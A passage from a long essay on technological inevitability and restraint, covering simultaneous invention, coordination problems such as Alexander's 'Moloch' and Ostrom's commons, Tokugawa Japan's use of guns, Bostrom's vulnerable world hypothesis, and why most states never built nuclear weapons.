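In reality, the chance probably changes over time. It may rise as related discoveries make an idea easier to find, or fall as researchers lose interest in the subject. The difference between the rows is more reliable than the exact figures, because important ideas attract more people, as Hill and Stein found with proteins.

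This supports the argument from competition, because the technologies that people worry about most, such as weapons and advanced AI, are also the ones whose importance is obvious to many capable people, which makes any single inventor unusually easy to replace. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Penicillin is a plausible example, since more than a decade passed before anybody took it seriously. Potter is less worried because his list includes both kinds of invention and still has many multiples, but he calls this weak evidence.

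### Coincidence without inevitability

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in 1979 that chance could produce much the same pattern of simultaneous inventions as we would expect if each invention became inevitable at a certain time.

Suppose that 100 ideas are within reach in a certain decade. Researchers make 100 discoveries during the decade, and each is equally likely to be any of the 100 ideas, because nobody knows what anyone else is doing. On average, people discover each idea once, but some ideas turn up several times and others not at all. If μ is the average, the chance that exactly *k* people discover a particular idea is close to

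*e*^(−μ) · μ^*k* ÷ *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events happen. With an average of 1, it gives:

- a 37 percent chance that nobody discovers the idea
- a 37 percent chance that exactly one person does
- a 26 percent chance that two or more people do

A historian who looks back on the decade sees only the 63 ideas that were discovered. Of these, 26 had more than one discoverer, or about 42 percent, which is close to the 38 percent of inventions for which Potter found a rival who succeeded or nearly did. Because the historian doesn't see the 37 ideas that nobody discovered, he or she might conclude that inventions appear as soon as they are possible.

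The model therefore weakens simultaneous invention as evidence about when inventions arrive, but it is more favorable to the claim that they arrive eventually. Chance alone determines which ideas come first in the model. If researchers keep working at the same rate, about 14 percent of the ideas are still undiscovered after twenty years, but fewer than 1 percent after fifty. This may be another reason why technology looks more deterministic to people who study long periods.

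Researchers crowd around promising ideas rather than picking at random. If an idea has an average of three discoverers instead of one, the chance that everybody misses it is only 5 percent. Researchers also read each other's work and stop working on a problem when somebody else has solved it. Merton used this to argue that many apparently solitary discoveries would have had a second discoverer if the first had not published. He was probably right about many of them, so counts of simultaneous inventions can understate how replaceable inventors are.

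### The same invention, made independently?

*Multiple Discovery* (Ione 1999) defines its subject as two or more people independently producing a similar theory or invention, so what counts as a multiple discovery depends heavily on what counts as similar. Bell Labs tried to patent the transistor in 1948, but Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea in 1926. Potter counts this as a multiple discovery because the mechanism Lilienfeld described could plausibly have worked. But Lilienfeld probably never built one, and could hardly have made it work with the materials of the time. His patent is good evidence that somebody else would have had the idea without Bell Labs, but weaker evidence that somebody else would have built a working transistor by 1948.

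Differences between two versions of an invention can also matter a lot to the people who live with them. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons both invented steam turbines in the 1880s, but of different types. De Laval's work is relevant to whether ships and power stations would have had turbines without Parsons, but it doesn't show that they would have had the same turbines at the same time.

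Some inventors who look independent were not. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, which makes it tougher and more elastic, but Hancock apparently began after studying a sample of Goodyear's. Others had taken part in the same discussions. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) studied this among engineers with similar training who set technical standards for mobile phones. Kang and Bekkers compared companies' patents with the standards body's records of 77 meetings, including who attended.

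Engineers from different companies were more likely to produce similar inventions after receiving the same information about the problems. The effect was larger among those who had met in person, for whom the likelihood rose up to about fivefold, to as much as 2.3 percentage points. People who attend the same meeting may already be interested in the same problem, so their conversations may not explain the whole increase. But at least some parallel inventions seem to come from shared information.

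This result only partly supports the argument from competition. One company that abstains is easy to replace, because its rivals' engineers have read the same documents. But if all the companies in the room abstained, their earlier inventions would be poor evidence that anybody outside it would soon do the work. Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* describes discoveries as "virtually inevitable" only when the knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. People can sometimes decide to turn their attention elsewhere, even though knowledge is hard to take back.

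Wars provide a better test of independence because they divide scientists who started with the same knowledge. Clancy describes Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger's study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Citations to the other side's research fell by 85 percent, and the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike with each year of the war. If science could advance in only one way, cutting communication should have led the two sides to duplicate more of each other's work. Some of the divergence may reflect what each side needed for the war, but in that case too, people's circumstances changed what they discovered.

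The Cold War lasted much longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might be able to help. When he finally asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Soviet mathematics was stronger in some subjects partly because Andrei Kolmogorov had attracted brilliant students to them in Moscow for decades. Clancy suggests that the trunk of the tree of knowledge, meaning its most important results, is fairly robust but the branches and twigs are not. He says he does not know how many of the most important Soviet results had an American counterpart, which would test the claim about the trunk more directly.

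### When, in what form and for what purpose

Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies are easy to restrain when they have good substitutes, and that full automation has none. But even if full automation is bound to arrive, people may still influence when it arrives, how companies design it and what it is used for.

Some critics of the essay argue that a few individuals can have enormous influence. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He may have prevented a nuclear war. His decision is a strong reason to reject the idea that nobody's choices matter, but it concerned the use of an existing technology. The same critics accept that physics and economic incentives constrain what people can build. Others concede that humanity coordinates badly now but argue that it could improve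 and then choose its own technological path. That is possible, but past inventions offer little evidence either way.

In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller calls himself a technodeterminist but rejects the essay's conclusion. His analogy is the end of the British Empire, which he thinks was inevitable because Britain was too small to govern so much territory forever. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, but in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions had to leave their homes. No one could have predicted these different outcomes just from knowing that each country would one day govern itself.

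An inventor's effect on the timing of an invention depends on how many others are trying to make it. If everybody else together has a 10 percent chance of making it each year, an inventor who abstains delays it by ten years on average. If the chance is 50 percent, the average delay is two years. In Bell's case it was probably very short, because Gray had a similar design at the patent office the same day. "Someone else would have done it" is therefore a poor excuse unless we know how soon they would have done it. Two extra years could be valuable if people spent them learning to use a dangerous technology safely. But many people could die during a two-year wait for a vaccine, and Keller worries about the people who will die if self-driving cars arrive late.

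Even when a technology is bound to arrive, its design can still vary. The blog post *technological inevitability* (2008) explains Thomas Hughes's finding that engineers could turn the same discoveries about electricity into several kinds of machine. Hughes also found that different societies built different power systems. In the 1890s a company in Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, while one in Osaka bought American generators that ran at 60. Japan was almost certain to get electricity, but it did not have to end up with two incompatible grids. It still has both, and after the 2011 earthquake the west of the country could send only a little power to the east. Reversing a choice that was easy to make in the 1890s would now be extremely expensive.

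Barnett and colleagues would probably reply that competition weeds out inferior designs, much as evolution gave octopuses and humans similar eyes. Drago answers that spiders have survived with eight eyes. Both are right about some technologies. Competition eliminates aeroplane designs that cannot fly, but it put little pressure on either 50- or 60-cycle electricity, since both work.

People can also disagree for decades about what a finished invention is for. From 1893 a company in Budapest used telephone lines to read the news to its subscribers and play them operas. American telephone companies sold the telephone mainly as a tool for business and errands, and for years some discouraged customers from chatting on it. Bell and Gray had arrived at nearly the same device on the same day, but that did not settle whether people would use it for business, entertainment or conversation.

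## Do those who hold back lose out?

Telephone companies in Budapest and America could use the same device for different purposes partly because they were not competing with each other. The argument's fourth step is about groups that do compete. If a company or country gives up something useful, rivals that keep it will supposedly take its customers or territory, until the only groups left are those that adopt everything useful.

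### Moloch

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes how this could happen. Moloch was a god to whom ancient people supposedly sacrificed children, and Allen Ginsberg used the name in his poem "Howl" for whatever makes civilisation cruel. Alexander uses it for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value and leaves nobody better off.

He imagines rats that settle on an empty island and have plenty of time to make art. They breed until there is barely enough food. Some then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of those rats die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, although no rat ever disliked it, and food is as scarce as before. The same thing can happen whenever rivals compete on one measure and one of them finds a way to do better on it by sacrificing something else. The others have to make the same sacrifice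 or disappear, and once they all have, it no longer gives anyone an advantage.

Alexander gives a numerical example in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of an older piece. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit by $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand farms wipes out their profits. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month.

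| Farms without filters | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farmer who disconnects a filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra waste, but the other 999 farms also lose $1 each. Once more than 300 farmers have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone used a filter, but each would earn even less by reconnecting. Once more than 700 have disconnected, farms that still use filters lose money, and their owners must either disconnect too or go out of business.

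The farmers could all sign a pact to use filters, but Alexander expects somebody to stay out and earn $999, and others to follow. His solution is for one farmer to declare himself "King of the Lake" and force everyone to use a filter. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because waste drifts across the boundaries.

But with Alexander's numbers, a pact can be worthwhile without including everyone. If 500 farms use filters and 500 don't, the members earn $200 each, whereas they would earn nothing if nobody used a filter. Each member would still prefer to leave and let the others pay. A pact of exactly 301 farms could prevent this by agreeing to disconnect all their filters if any member leaves. Each member earns $1 by staying and would earn nothing after leaving. The threat is believable because the remaining 300 would earn nothing even if they kept their filters. In a pact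 of 600, the remaining members would each lose $299 by carrying out the threat, so somebody might leave and bet that they wouldn't.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, disputes the assumption that people are completely selfish. In another of Alexander's examples, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses or speaks against the rule. They all hate the rule but obey it because they expect others to enforce it. The reply suggests somebody could complain at a family dinner. Relatives are unlikely to kill each other, so they would discover that they agreed, and could then approach friends they trusted.

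Hated customs might well collapse in this way, but competing companies and countries often lack that kind of trust. They usually deal with each other repeatedly, though, which gives them a reason to cooperate. The reply also gives the example of PayPal, where many staff worked 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's X.com. In March 2000 the two companies agreed to merge because their leaders feared that a financial crash would ruin both. Countries can rarely end a rivalry by merging, and when companies do, their customers may have to pay more.

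### What holds the process back

If competition always destroyed everything else that people value, nearly everyone would live on the edge of starvation. Alexander gives four reasons why they don't.

Spare resources can reduce the pressure to compete. When a dead whale sinks to the seabed, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, so for a while they hardly need to compete. Alexander thinks that people today are enjoying a similar period of plenty and can therefore spend time on art and philosophy. Physical limits also restrain competitors. A slave owner who gives slaves no food or sleep soon gets less work out of them, so greater cruelty eventually stops being profitable.

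Competitors also often have to please people to win. An Ethiopian coffee plantation desperate to cut costs must still grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer wages that local workers will accept. This protection disappears if the owners find a pesticide that raises the harvest but makes customers ill, and the customers don't know about it. Lastly, people can coordinate to enforce rules. Governments do this with laws and police, but students also do it when they shun cheats.

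Alexander expects technology to weaken all four restraints. Drugs or robots could remove the physical limits on how hard an owner can drive workers. Machines that copied themselves could use up spare resources as fast as people found them. Companies would no longer need to please workers whom robots had replaced. He thinks the internet could help people organise, but that organising would not help against a hostile AI more powerful than all of humanity combined.

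His solution is to build a superintelligent AI that shares human values and let it suppress all harmful competition, as a gardener removes weeds. He compares this to monarchy, because a ruler who has permanently won every competition no longer has to sacrifice anything to keep winning.

Real monarchs depend on generals and officials who might replace them. A superintelligence might be more secure, but its builders would be competing with each other while they decided what it should value, so they might sacrifice the values it was supposed to protect. Alexander also accepts that giving one ruler so much power risks tyranny, and he calls the choice between tyranny and destructive competition a really hard problem.

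### Competition between societies

Dafoe applies a similar idea to whole societies. He calls his thesis, that competition pushes them towards the technologies that make them strong, military-economic adaptationism. It works in three steps:

1. Societies differ. Some try a new weapon, crop or way of organising work, and others don't.
2. They compete for land, trade and security, and some of these differences affect who wins.
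3. The winners conquer or displace the losers, or the losers copy the winners to avoid that fate.

Societies can therefore end up with similar technologies even if they started with different values and nobody planned the result. These technologies need not make people happier. In his 2025 interview, Dafoe gave the example of farming, which seems to have made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. But farming could feed many more people than hunting could on the same land, so farmers had more people to fight for it.

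The reply to Alexander attributes the poor health of early farmers to ignorance about diet rather than to competition. Such ignorance may explain why people took up farming, but not why hunters so often lost their land to farmers. Ancient DNA suggests that farming spread across Europe mainly because farmers moved in, rather than local hunters copying them.

The thesis needs strong competition, a large advantage and enough time. Suppose that a country produces 1 percent of the world's output and gains 1 percent a year on everyone else. It will produce half of the world's output after

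ln 99 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 460 years

If it gains only 0.1 percent a year, this takes about 4,600 years. In that time, a war, a famine or a bad government could easily matter more than the original advantage. Farming took more than two thousand years to spread from Greece to Britain.

Conquest can be much faster. Hernán Cortés and his allies destroyed the Aztec empire in two years. But steel and guns were only part of the reason. Smallpox killed a large share of the population, and tens of thousands of local people fought on his side.

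### Japan and the gun

Japan is the most famous example of a society that supposedly gave up a powerful technology. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, told the story in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. As Kirkus Reviews summarised it, Japanese craftsmen soon improved the guns, for example with a waterproof cover for firing in the rain. By 1575 guns had beaten swords in battle. But after 1637, Perrin wrote, the Japanese gave up guns for more than two hundred years.

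Perrin hoped that Japan's experiment would encourage people who were trying to control nuclear weapons. In a passage quoted on a Nippon Foundation site, he wrote that it should be a model for the whole world. He also thought it proved that a country could be prosperous and civilised without economic growth. Watt (1979), reviewing Perrin's book in *A Giant Step Back*, could not see how the experiment proved this. Japan's population also grew a great deal during the seventeenth century, so Japan is a poor example of an economy without growth.

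Japanese historians have a more basic objection, that the Japanese never gave up their guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence from the records of domains, the territories of feudal lords. In 1687 peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and there were 586 guns by 1836. Peasants used them mainly to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. After a rebellion in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them the next year. Enomoto says that *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) also refutes Perrin.

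People in Japan did change how they used guns under the shogunate, the military government through which the Tokugawa family ruled from 1603. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also came to an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. When villagers took guns to a protest, they fired them only as signals.

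The Japanese also did little to improve their guns. In the mid-nineteenth century most still had matchlocks, which a soldier fired with a smouldering cord, while Western armies had moved on to more reliable designs. Part of the reason was that Japan was at peace, and lords who did not expect a war had little use for better guns.

This period of peace and isolation ended in 1853, when the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships, two of them steam-powered. He demanded that Japan open its ports, and the shogunate agreed the following year. Later treaties limited the tariffs Japan could charge and exempted foreigners from its courts. Western ships also shelled two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, which then bought modern weapons and led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. The new Meiji government abolished the domains, drafted commoners into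 a modern army and built railways. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

Dafoe's thesis explains much of this well. Japanese lords improved their guns while they were fighting each other, and largely stopped when the shogunate had ended the wars and no foreign power threatened them. Once a much stronger rival arrived, reformers took only fifteen years to seize power and begin copying its technology. Steamships had also made Japan's distance from other countries less of a protection, so a country that wanted to hold back today could not rely on an ocean to protect it.

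Tokugawa Japan went two centuries without competition forcing it to change, and most people who lived there never saw a war. When its rulers finally had to catch up, they did so in about fifty years. They lost some control over trade and the courts in the meantime, but recovered all of it by 1911. Other countries that fell behind lost far more, and many became colonies. Japan may have been lucky, since the Crimean War and then the American Civil War occupied several of the strongest powers during its most vulnerable years.

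It is also doubtful that restraint with guns made Japan vulnerable. China never stopped fighting wars with guns and cannon, but Britain still defeated it in 1842. Both countries were weak mainly because they had not industrialised. The Tokugawa never decided against steam engines, but their restrictions on foreign contact may have made it harder to learn about such machines. If so, isolation did Japan more harm than restraint with guns.

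### How much room does competition leave?

Because few countries have disappeared through conquest since 1945, much of the pressure in Dafoe's theory now has to come from trade or fear. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. When rebels with Nicaraguan support invaded in 1955, the Organization of American States helped stop them. Costa Rica could hold back because it belonged to a group that would defend it. A country without such allies, or with a more powerful enemy, would take a much greater risk by giving up its army.

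Some groups grow while refusing technologies that almost everyone else has adopted. Most Amish communities in North America forbid their members to own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid. The Amish population has more than doubled since 2000, to about 400,000, because families are large and most children stay. But the Amish rely on the American and Canadian governments for protection and on other people's hospitals, so they are good evidence that a small group can hold back inside a strong country, but not that the country could do the same.

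Many technologies also bring so little military or economic advantage that a country loses almost nothing by refusing them. Alexander thought no philosophy would justify building the huge indoor copies of Venice and Rome in the desert at Las Vegas, and saw them as the result of people following their incentives. Competition between countries cannot explain these casinos, because banning them would hardly make a country easier to invade. The thesis is most convincing for technologies with many uses, such as steam power, and for weapons that change who wins a war.

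Competition between groups can also reward restraint. If farmers on a second lake beside Alexander's agreed on filters and enforced the rule, each would earn $700 a month, while farmers on the polluted lake would earn nothing. The cooperating farmers could soon afford to buy out their neighbours and install filters there too. The Tokugawa peace similarly let lords and peasants spend less on fighting each other. But cooperation within a group doesn't necessarily make it peaceful towards outsiders. The Meiji government also ended rivalry between domains, then used the country's combined strength to fight China and Russia.

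### Agreements that last

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin made an argument much like Alexander's. If ten herders share a pasture, an extra cow might be worth 100 to its owner but do 200 worth of damage to the grass, a loss of 20 for each herder. The owner gains 80, but the group loses 100. Every herder therefore keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought people could avoid this only by dividing the resource into private property or by agreeing to coerce each other.

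In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people managed shared resources. One of her cases was the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pastures than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. The villagers managed the pastures in common for centuries.

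She also described the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey, who had fought over the best places to fish. In the 1970s they worked out a system. Each September about a hundred of them drew lots for starting places, and they then moved along the coast by one place a day, so everybody got a turn at the best ones. If somebody took a good place out of turn, the fisherman whose day it was would be there to object.

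Ostrom found that agreements of this kind tended to last under eight conditions:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most of the people affected can help to change the rules.
- The people who check for violations are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated violations.
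- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
- If the resource is large, local groups belong to larger organisations that coordinate them.

Tokugawa villages met several of these conditions in controlling guns. Each domain kept a register, but villagers decided who could have a gun. In one case Enomoto describes, they refused to renew a man's permission because they thought he was selfish, and gave the gun to somebody they trusted. But the shogunate threatened to kill whole villages, which did not meet the condition that penalties start small.

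Ostrom mainly studied agreements that had survived, so we can't tell from her cases how often people succeed. But she also studied failures, which met fewer of the conditions. In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for her list. Hardin wrote in 1998 that he should have said his argument applied to *unmanaged* commons.

A strong government can also manage a resource badly. Canada had been setting limits on the northern cod catch since 1977, but its scientists overestimated how many cod there were, so the limits were too high. The fishery collapsed, and the government had to close it in 1992. Alexander blames the collapse on resistance to regulation, but the catch was already regulated. Similarly, a King of the Lake who misjudged the pollution could ruin every farm at once.

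Agreements are harder to sustain among strangers. In another of Alexander's examples, a company has a million customers who each pay it $100 a year, and it earns an extra $10 million by doing something that horrifies them. Buying from a rival would cost each customer $50 more, and the company would lose money only if more than 100,000 left. The customers don't know each other and can't see who is still buying. By contrast, the hundred or so people who fished in Alanya shared the same stretch of water and could see each other's boats.

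### When a few violators are enough

In a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom described a situation in which agreements like Ostrom's would often fail. He calls it the "semi-anarchic default condition" and thinks the world is in it now. It has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries think their security is at stake.
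- People and governments have many different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He does not claim to know this is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

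Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by running an electric current through a piece of metal between sheets of glass. If one person in ten million wanted to cause as much destruction as possible, there would be about 800 such people in the world. Even if each had only a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that they would all fail would be about 1 in 3,000. Alexander's lake is far less fragile, because even when 699 farms pollute, those that use filters still earn more than they would if no farm used them.

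Several of Ostrom's conditions would fail in such a world. Neighbours could not check what billions of people did in private. A small first penalty would be useless if the first violation destroyed a city, and no penalty would deter someone willing to die. Local groups could watch their own members, but no larger organisation would have the power to deal with a country that refused to take part.

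Governments could also cause a disaster without such people. Bostrom imagines nuclear weapons that let whichever country strikes first destroy its enemy's ability to retaliate. Each government might then attack for fear that the other was about to. Policing individuals would not prevent this, but only a few governments would have to reach an agreement. They would be closer in number to the fishermen of Alanya than to the customers in Alexander's boycott, although they would find it much harder than the fishermen did to see what the others were doing.

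Bostrom considers stronger global governance and much more intensive policing, including a device everyone would have to wear to let the authorities see and hear what they were doing. He acknowledges that a government could use this to oppress people. This is the choice Alexander found so hard, and these measures would be justified only if the technology were nearly as easy to use as the imaginary bomb. To make a real nuclear bomb, a country needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either usually requires large industrial plants that inspectors can look for.

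## Weapons that states gave up or never built

Most of the countries that could build nuclear weapons never have. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build a bomb quickly if they wanted one, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The difficulty of enriching uranium is one reason so few countries have them, but it cannot be the main reason.

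The argument's fifth step is that agreements to hold back do not last. Weapons are a hard test for such agreements, because a country that gives up a useful weapon while its enemy keeps it may lose a war. If agreements sometimes last even here, the fifth step is too sweeping, but even if they collapse, agreements might still work for technologies that matter less to a country's survival.

### How to recognise restraint

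The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. This is weak evidence of self-control, because a country with thousands of smaller bombs can already destroy every city it might want to.

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that is within reach and offers some advantage. Four questions help to distinguish it from a lack of interest:

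- Was the technology feasible, or could a serious effort have made it so?
- Did anyone who could have built it expect to gain from it?
- What stopped them?
- How long did they hold back, and did they have dangerous enemies at the time?

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes several dozen, including Teller's bomb, radioactive "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and weapons that alter the weather.

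States probably gave up some of these weapons because they did not work well. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft seeded clouds to make rain fall on enemy supply routes, but Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, calls the technology limited and unreliable. Governments therefore gave up little when they banned hostile changes to the weather in 1977. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect their crews, and long-range missiles soon did much the same job. The list also includes Japan's ban on firearms, although villagers kept their guns.

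Maas also warns that people remember the weapons governments built and forget the ones they rejected. When they do hear of a rejected weapon, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. What officials believed and spent at the time is better evidence than hindsight.

AI Impacts, which published Grace's essay, uses a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three cases that the group has investigated, all of them civilian. It lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and landmines only as plausible cases that the group has not studied.

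*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains that AI Impacts' main doubt about its three cases is how much any one company or government would have gained, even though society would have gained a great deal. This doubt mostly does not apply to weapons, because a country that builds one gets most of the military benefit itself.

On this stricter definition, a country that drops a weapon because it costs too much has not resisted a temptation. The distinction matters for judging whether governments ever put the safety of strangers above their own advantage. But holding back for any reason, if it lasted, would be enough to show that not every useful weapon is bound to spread.

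### The substitutes test

Barnett and colleagues think most examples of restraint are irrelevant because they involve technologies that have substitutes. A country can easily do without nuclear power, for instance, because it can burn coal or gas instead. They argue that the real test is whether countries give up a technology that does something nothing else can do. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful than any conventional bomb. Many countries built them and kept stockpiling them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They also cite strong encryption, which the United States classified as a munition and tried to restrict in the 1990s. The attempt collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

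Humanity as a whole has not given up nuclear weapons. Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace institute's latest yearbook.

Individual countries have a much better record. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme. Sixteen or seventeen started one (summaries of the paper differ), and ten obtained weapons they could deliver. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its bombs, so 22 of the 31 have none today. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the nuclear weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union collapsed.

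Leaders in the 1960s expected far more countries to acquire nuclear weapons than did. In a 1960 election debate quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), John F. Kennedy cited indications that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have "a nuclear capacity" by 1964. As president, Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The table compares his numbers with what happened.

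| Year | Kennedy's number | Countries with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 6, or 7 with India |
| 2026 | – | 9 |

India is a doubtful case in 1975 because it had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but had not yet built a deliverable weapon. According to Bunk, a website on American history, the CIA concluded after that explosion that ten other countries had the potential and the incentives to follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons.

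Kennedy was partly right about what countries would be able to do, and his second forecast was a warning about what might happen without a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial ban five months later. Governments also tried to stop the bomb from spreading in other ways. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) calls the belief that nuclear power would spread the bomb at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy". Because governments believed it, they watched nuclear power programmes closely, so a country with such a programme is now more likely to get caught if it also tries to build weapons. It also has more to lose from sanctions.

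In the main agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the countries that had them promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to work towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons.

A determined government can deceive nuclear inspectors. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined the treaty, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. But in more than half a century, North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty and then obtained the bomb.

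Barnett and colleagues could reply that many of the countries without nuclear weapons had a substitute. West Germany and Japan relied on American weapons to deter an attack, so they gave up owning nuclear weapons but largely kept their protection. This is a good answer for America's allies, but it is less convincing for Sweden and Switzerland, which belonged to no alliance, or for South Africa, which had been isolated for years.

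The reply also makes the test harder to fail. If allies and other weapons count as substitutes, anyone who looks for a substitute after a country has given up a weapon will nearly always find one. The test is fair only if people say beforehand which technologies have no substitute.

### Three reasons to build a bomb

Sagan set out three explanations of why countries build nuclear weapons and why some stop. The first is security. A country builds a bomb in response to a serious threat, usually another country's bomb, and may give up its own once the threat fades. Stalin demanded one as soon as he learned of Hiroshima. China wanted one after American nuclear threats in the 1950s, India after China's test in 1964, and Pakistan after India's test. This explanation applies the argument's fourth step to the bomb, and Sagan says most American policymakers and scholars in his field accepted it.

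Sagan's second explanation is domestic politics. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, about ten years after its rival China tested a bomb and less than three years after India defeated its other rival, Pakistan. The prime minister, Indira Gandhi, was dealing with riots and a railway strike at the time. Public support for her rose by a third in the month after the explosion, and 90 percent of the people who knew about it said they were personally proud. Sagan accepts that this does not prove why she approved the explosion, but he thinks the evidence for a domestic motive is stronger than that for a security motive.

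South Africa fits this explanation well. President F. W. de Klerk said the country had built six bombs to deter the Soviet Union and its allies, especially after Cuban troops began arriving in Angola in 1975. But research had started in 1971, and the prime minister approved building explosive devices in 1974. The nuclear and mining industries had promoted the work because they wanted explosives for mining and a better reputation among foreign scientists. Nobody consulted the armed forces about the design, and the first device was too big for an aircraft to carry.

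In September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling South Africa's nuclear bombs. His government burned the programme's plans and design documents before telling the public that the programme had existed. Sagan infers that officials feared leaving the bomb to the African National Congress, which was likely to take power.

Accounts differ on Argentina and Brazil. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports former US Air Force secretary Thomas Reed's view that they chose to forgo the bomb once the Cold War had ended. Sagan dates the change to the 1980s, when new civilian governments wanted foreign trade more than costly military-run projects. Argentina had lost a war to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, which should have made it want the bomb more if security were the main motive.

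In Sagan's third explanation, countries acquire weapons partly because their leaders think a modern state ought to have them, which is also why small, poor countries acquire national airlines. His main example is France. Several facts weigh against the explanation many historians give, that France built the bomb because it no longer trusted the United States to protect it. These historians say the Suez crisis of 1956 settled the matter, when Soviet threats and American pressure forced France to withdraw its troops from Egypt, but the French government had begun secret weapons research in 1954. Britain already had the bomb in 1956 and had to withdraw from Egypt too. West Germany, Italy, Norway and several other countries faced a similar Soviet threat and did not build the bomb.

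French leaders talked about the bomb as a matter of rank. France had been a great power before the Second World War and was losing its empire. When a strategist sent President Charles de Gaulle a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle thanked him for the analysis but wrote that the only important question was "Will France remain France?"

### Prestige for refusing

Competition for status can lead countries to seek nuclear weapons, but Sagan argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty turned it into a reason to forgo them. In the 1960s a country gained prestige by joining "the nuclear club", but by the 1990s it gained more by joining the countries that kept to the treaty.

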